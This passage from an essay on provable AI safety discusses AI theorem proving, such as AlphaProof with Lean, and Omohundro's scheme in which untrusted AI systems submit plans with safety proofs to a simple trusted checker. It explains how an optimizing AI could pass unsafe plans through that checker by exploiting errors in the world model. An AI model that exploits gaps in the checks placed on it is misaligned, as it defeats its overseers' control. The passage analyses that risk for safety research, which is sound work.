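In his 2024 comments, Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. He thought this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, trained by reinforcement learning with the proof checker Lean, had just solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems now produce large machine-checked proofs quickly.

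Proofs that take little effort or compute would remove some of the obstacles described in earlier sections. AI might find compact certificates that are much easier to check than to discover, which could reduce the thousands of GPU-hours needed to verify an emergency brake. Formal checking would also expose gaps in existing proofs. For example, a proof checker would have rejected the safety theorem for SLS² until someone either bounded the error of its linear approximation or stated the assumption that there was none.

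The same checker would have accepted exchangeability as an assumption without testing whether it held for the robot. Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proof becomes easier, and notes that outsiders will also need evidence that a proof applies to the system in use.

Suppose a hand-written safety argument has a 2% chance of containing a fatal error, and its world model has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. Perfect proof checking would lower the upper bound on the total risk from 7% to 5%, and lowering it further would require reducing the chance that the model is wrong.

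Better proofs can sometimes reduce the amount of evidence needed, as a sharper statistical inequality does, but only to a limit. The lower bound on the number of trials in Zhu and colleagues' example and Vovk's impossibility result are both theorems, so a more capable prover cannot overturn them. Further progress requires more observations or stronger assumptions about the environment, and those assumptions also need support.

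Errors in the world model also become more dangerous when proofs are easy to find. Omohundro wants untrusted AI systems to submit plans with proofs of safety that a simple trusted program can check. If proofs are hard to find, few plans will pass, so few unsafe plans will pass because of errors in the model. A powerful prover can certify nearly every plan that is safe in the model, and an AI that searches these plans for the highest predicted reward is again subject to the optimizer's curse.
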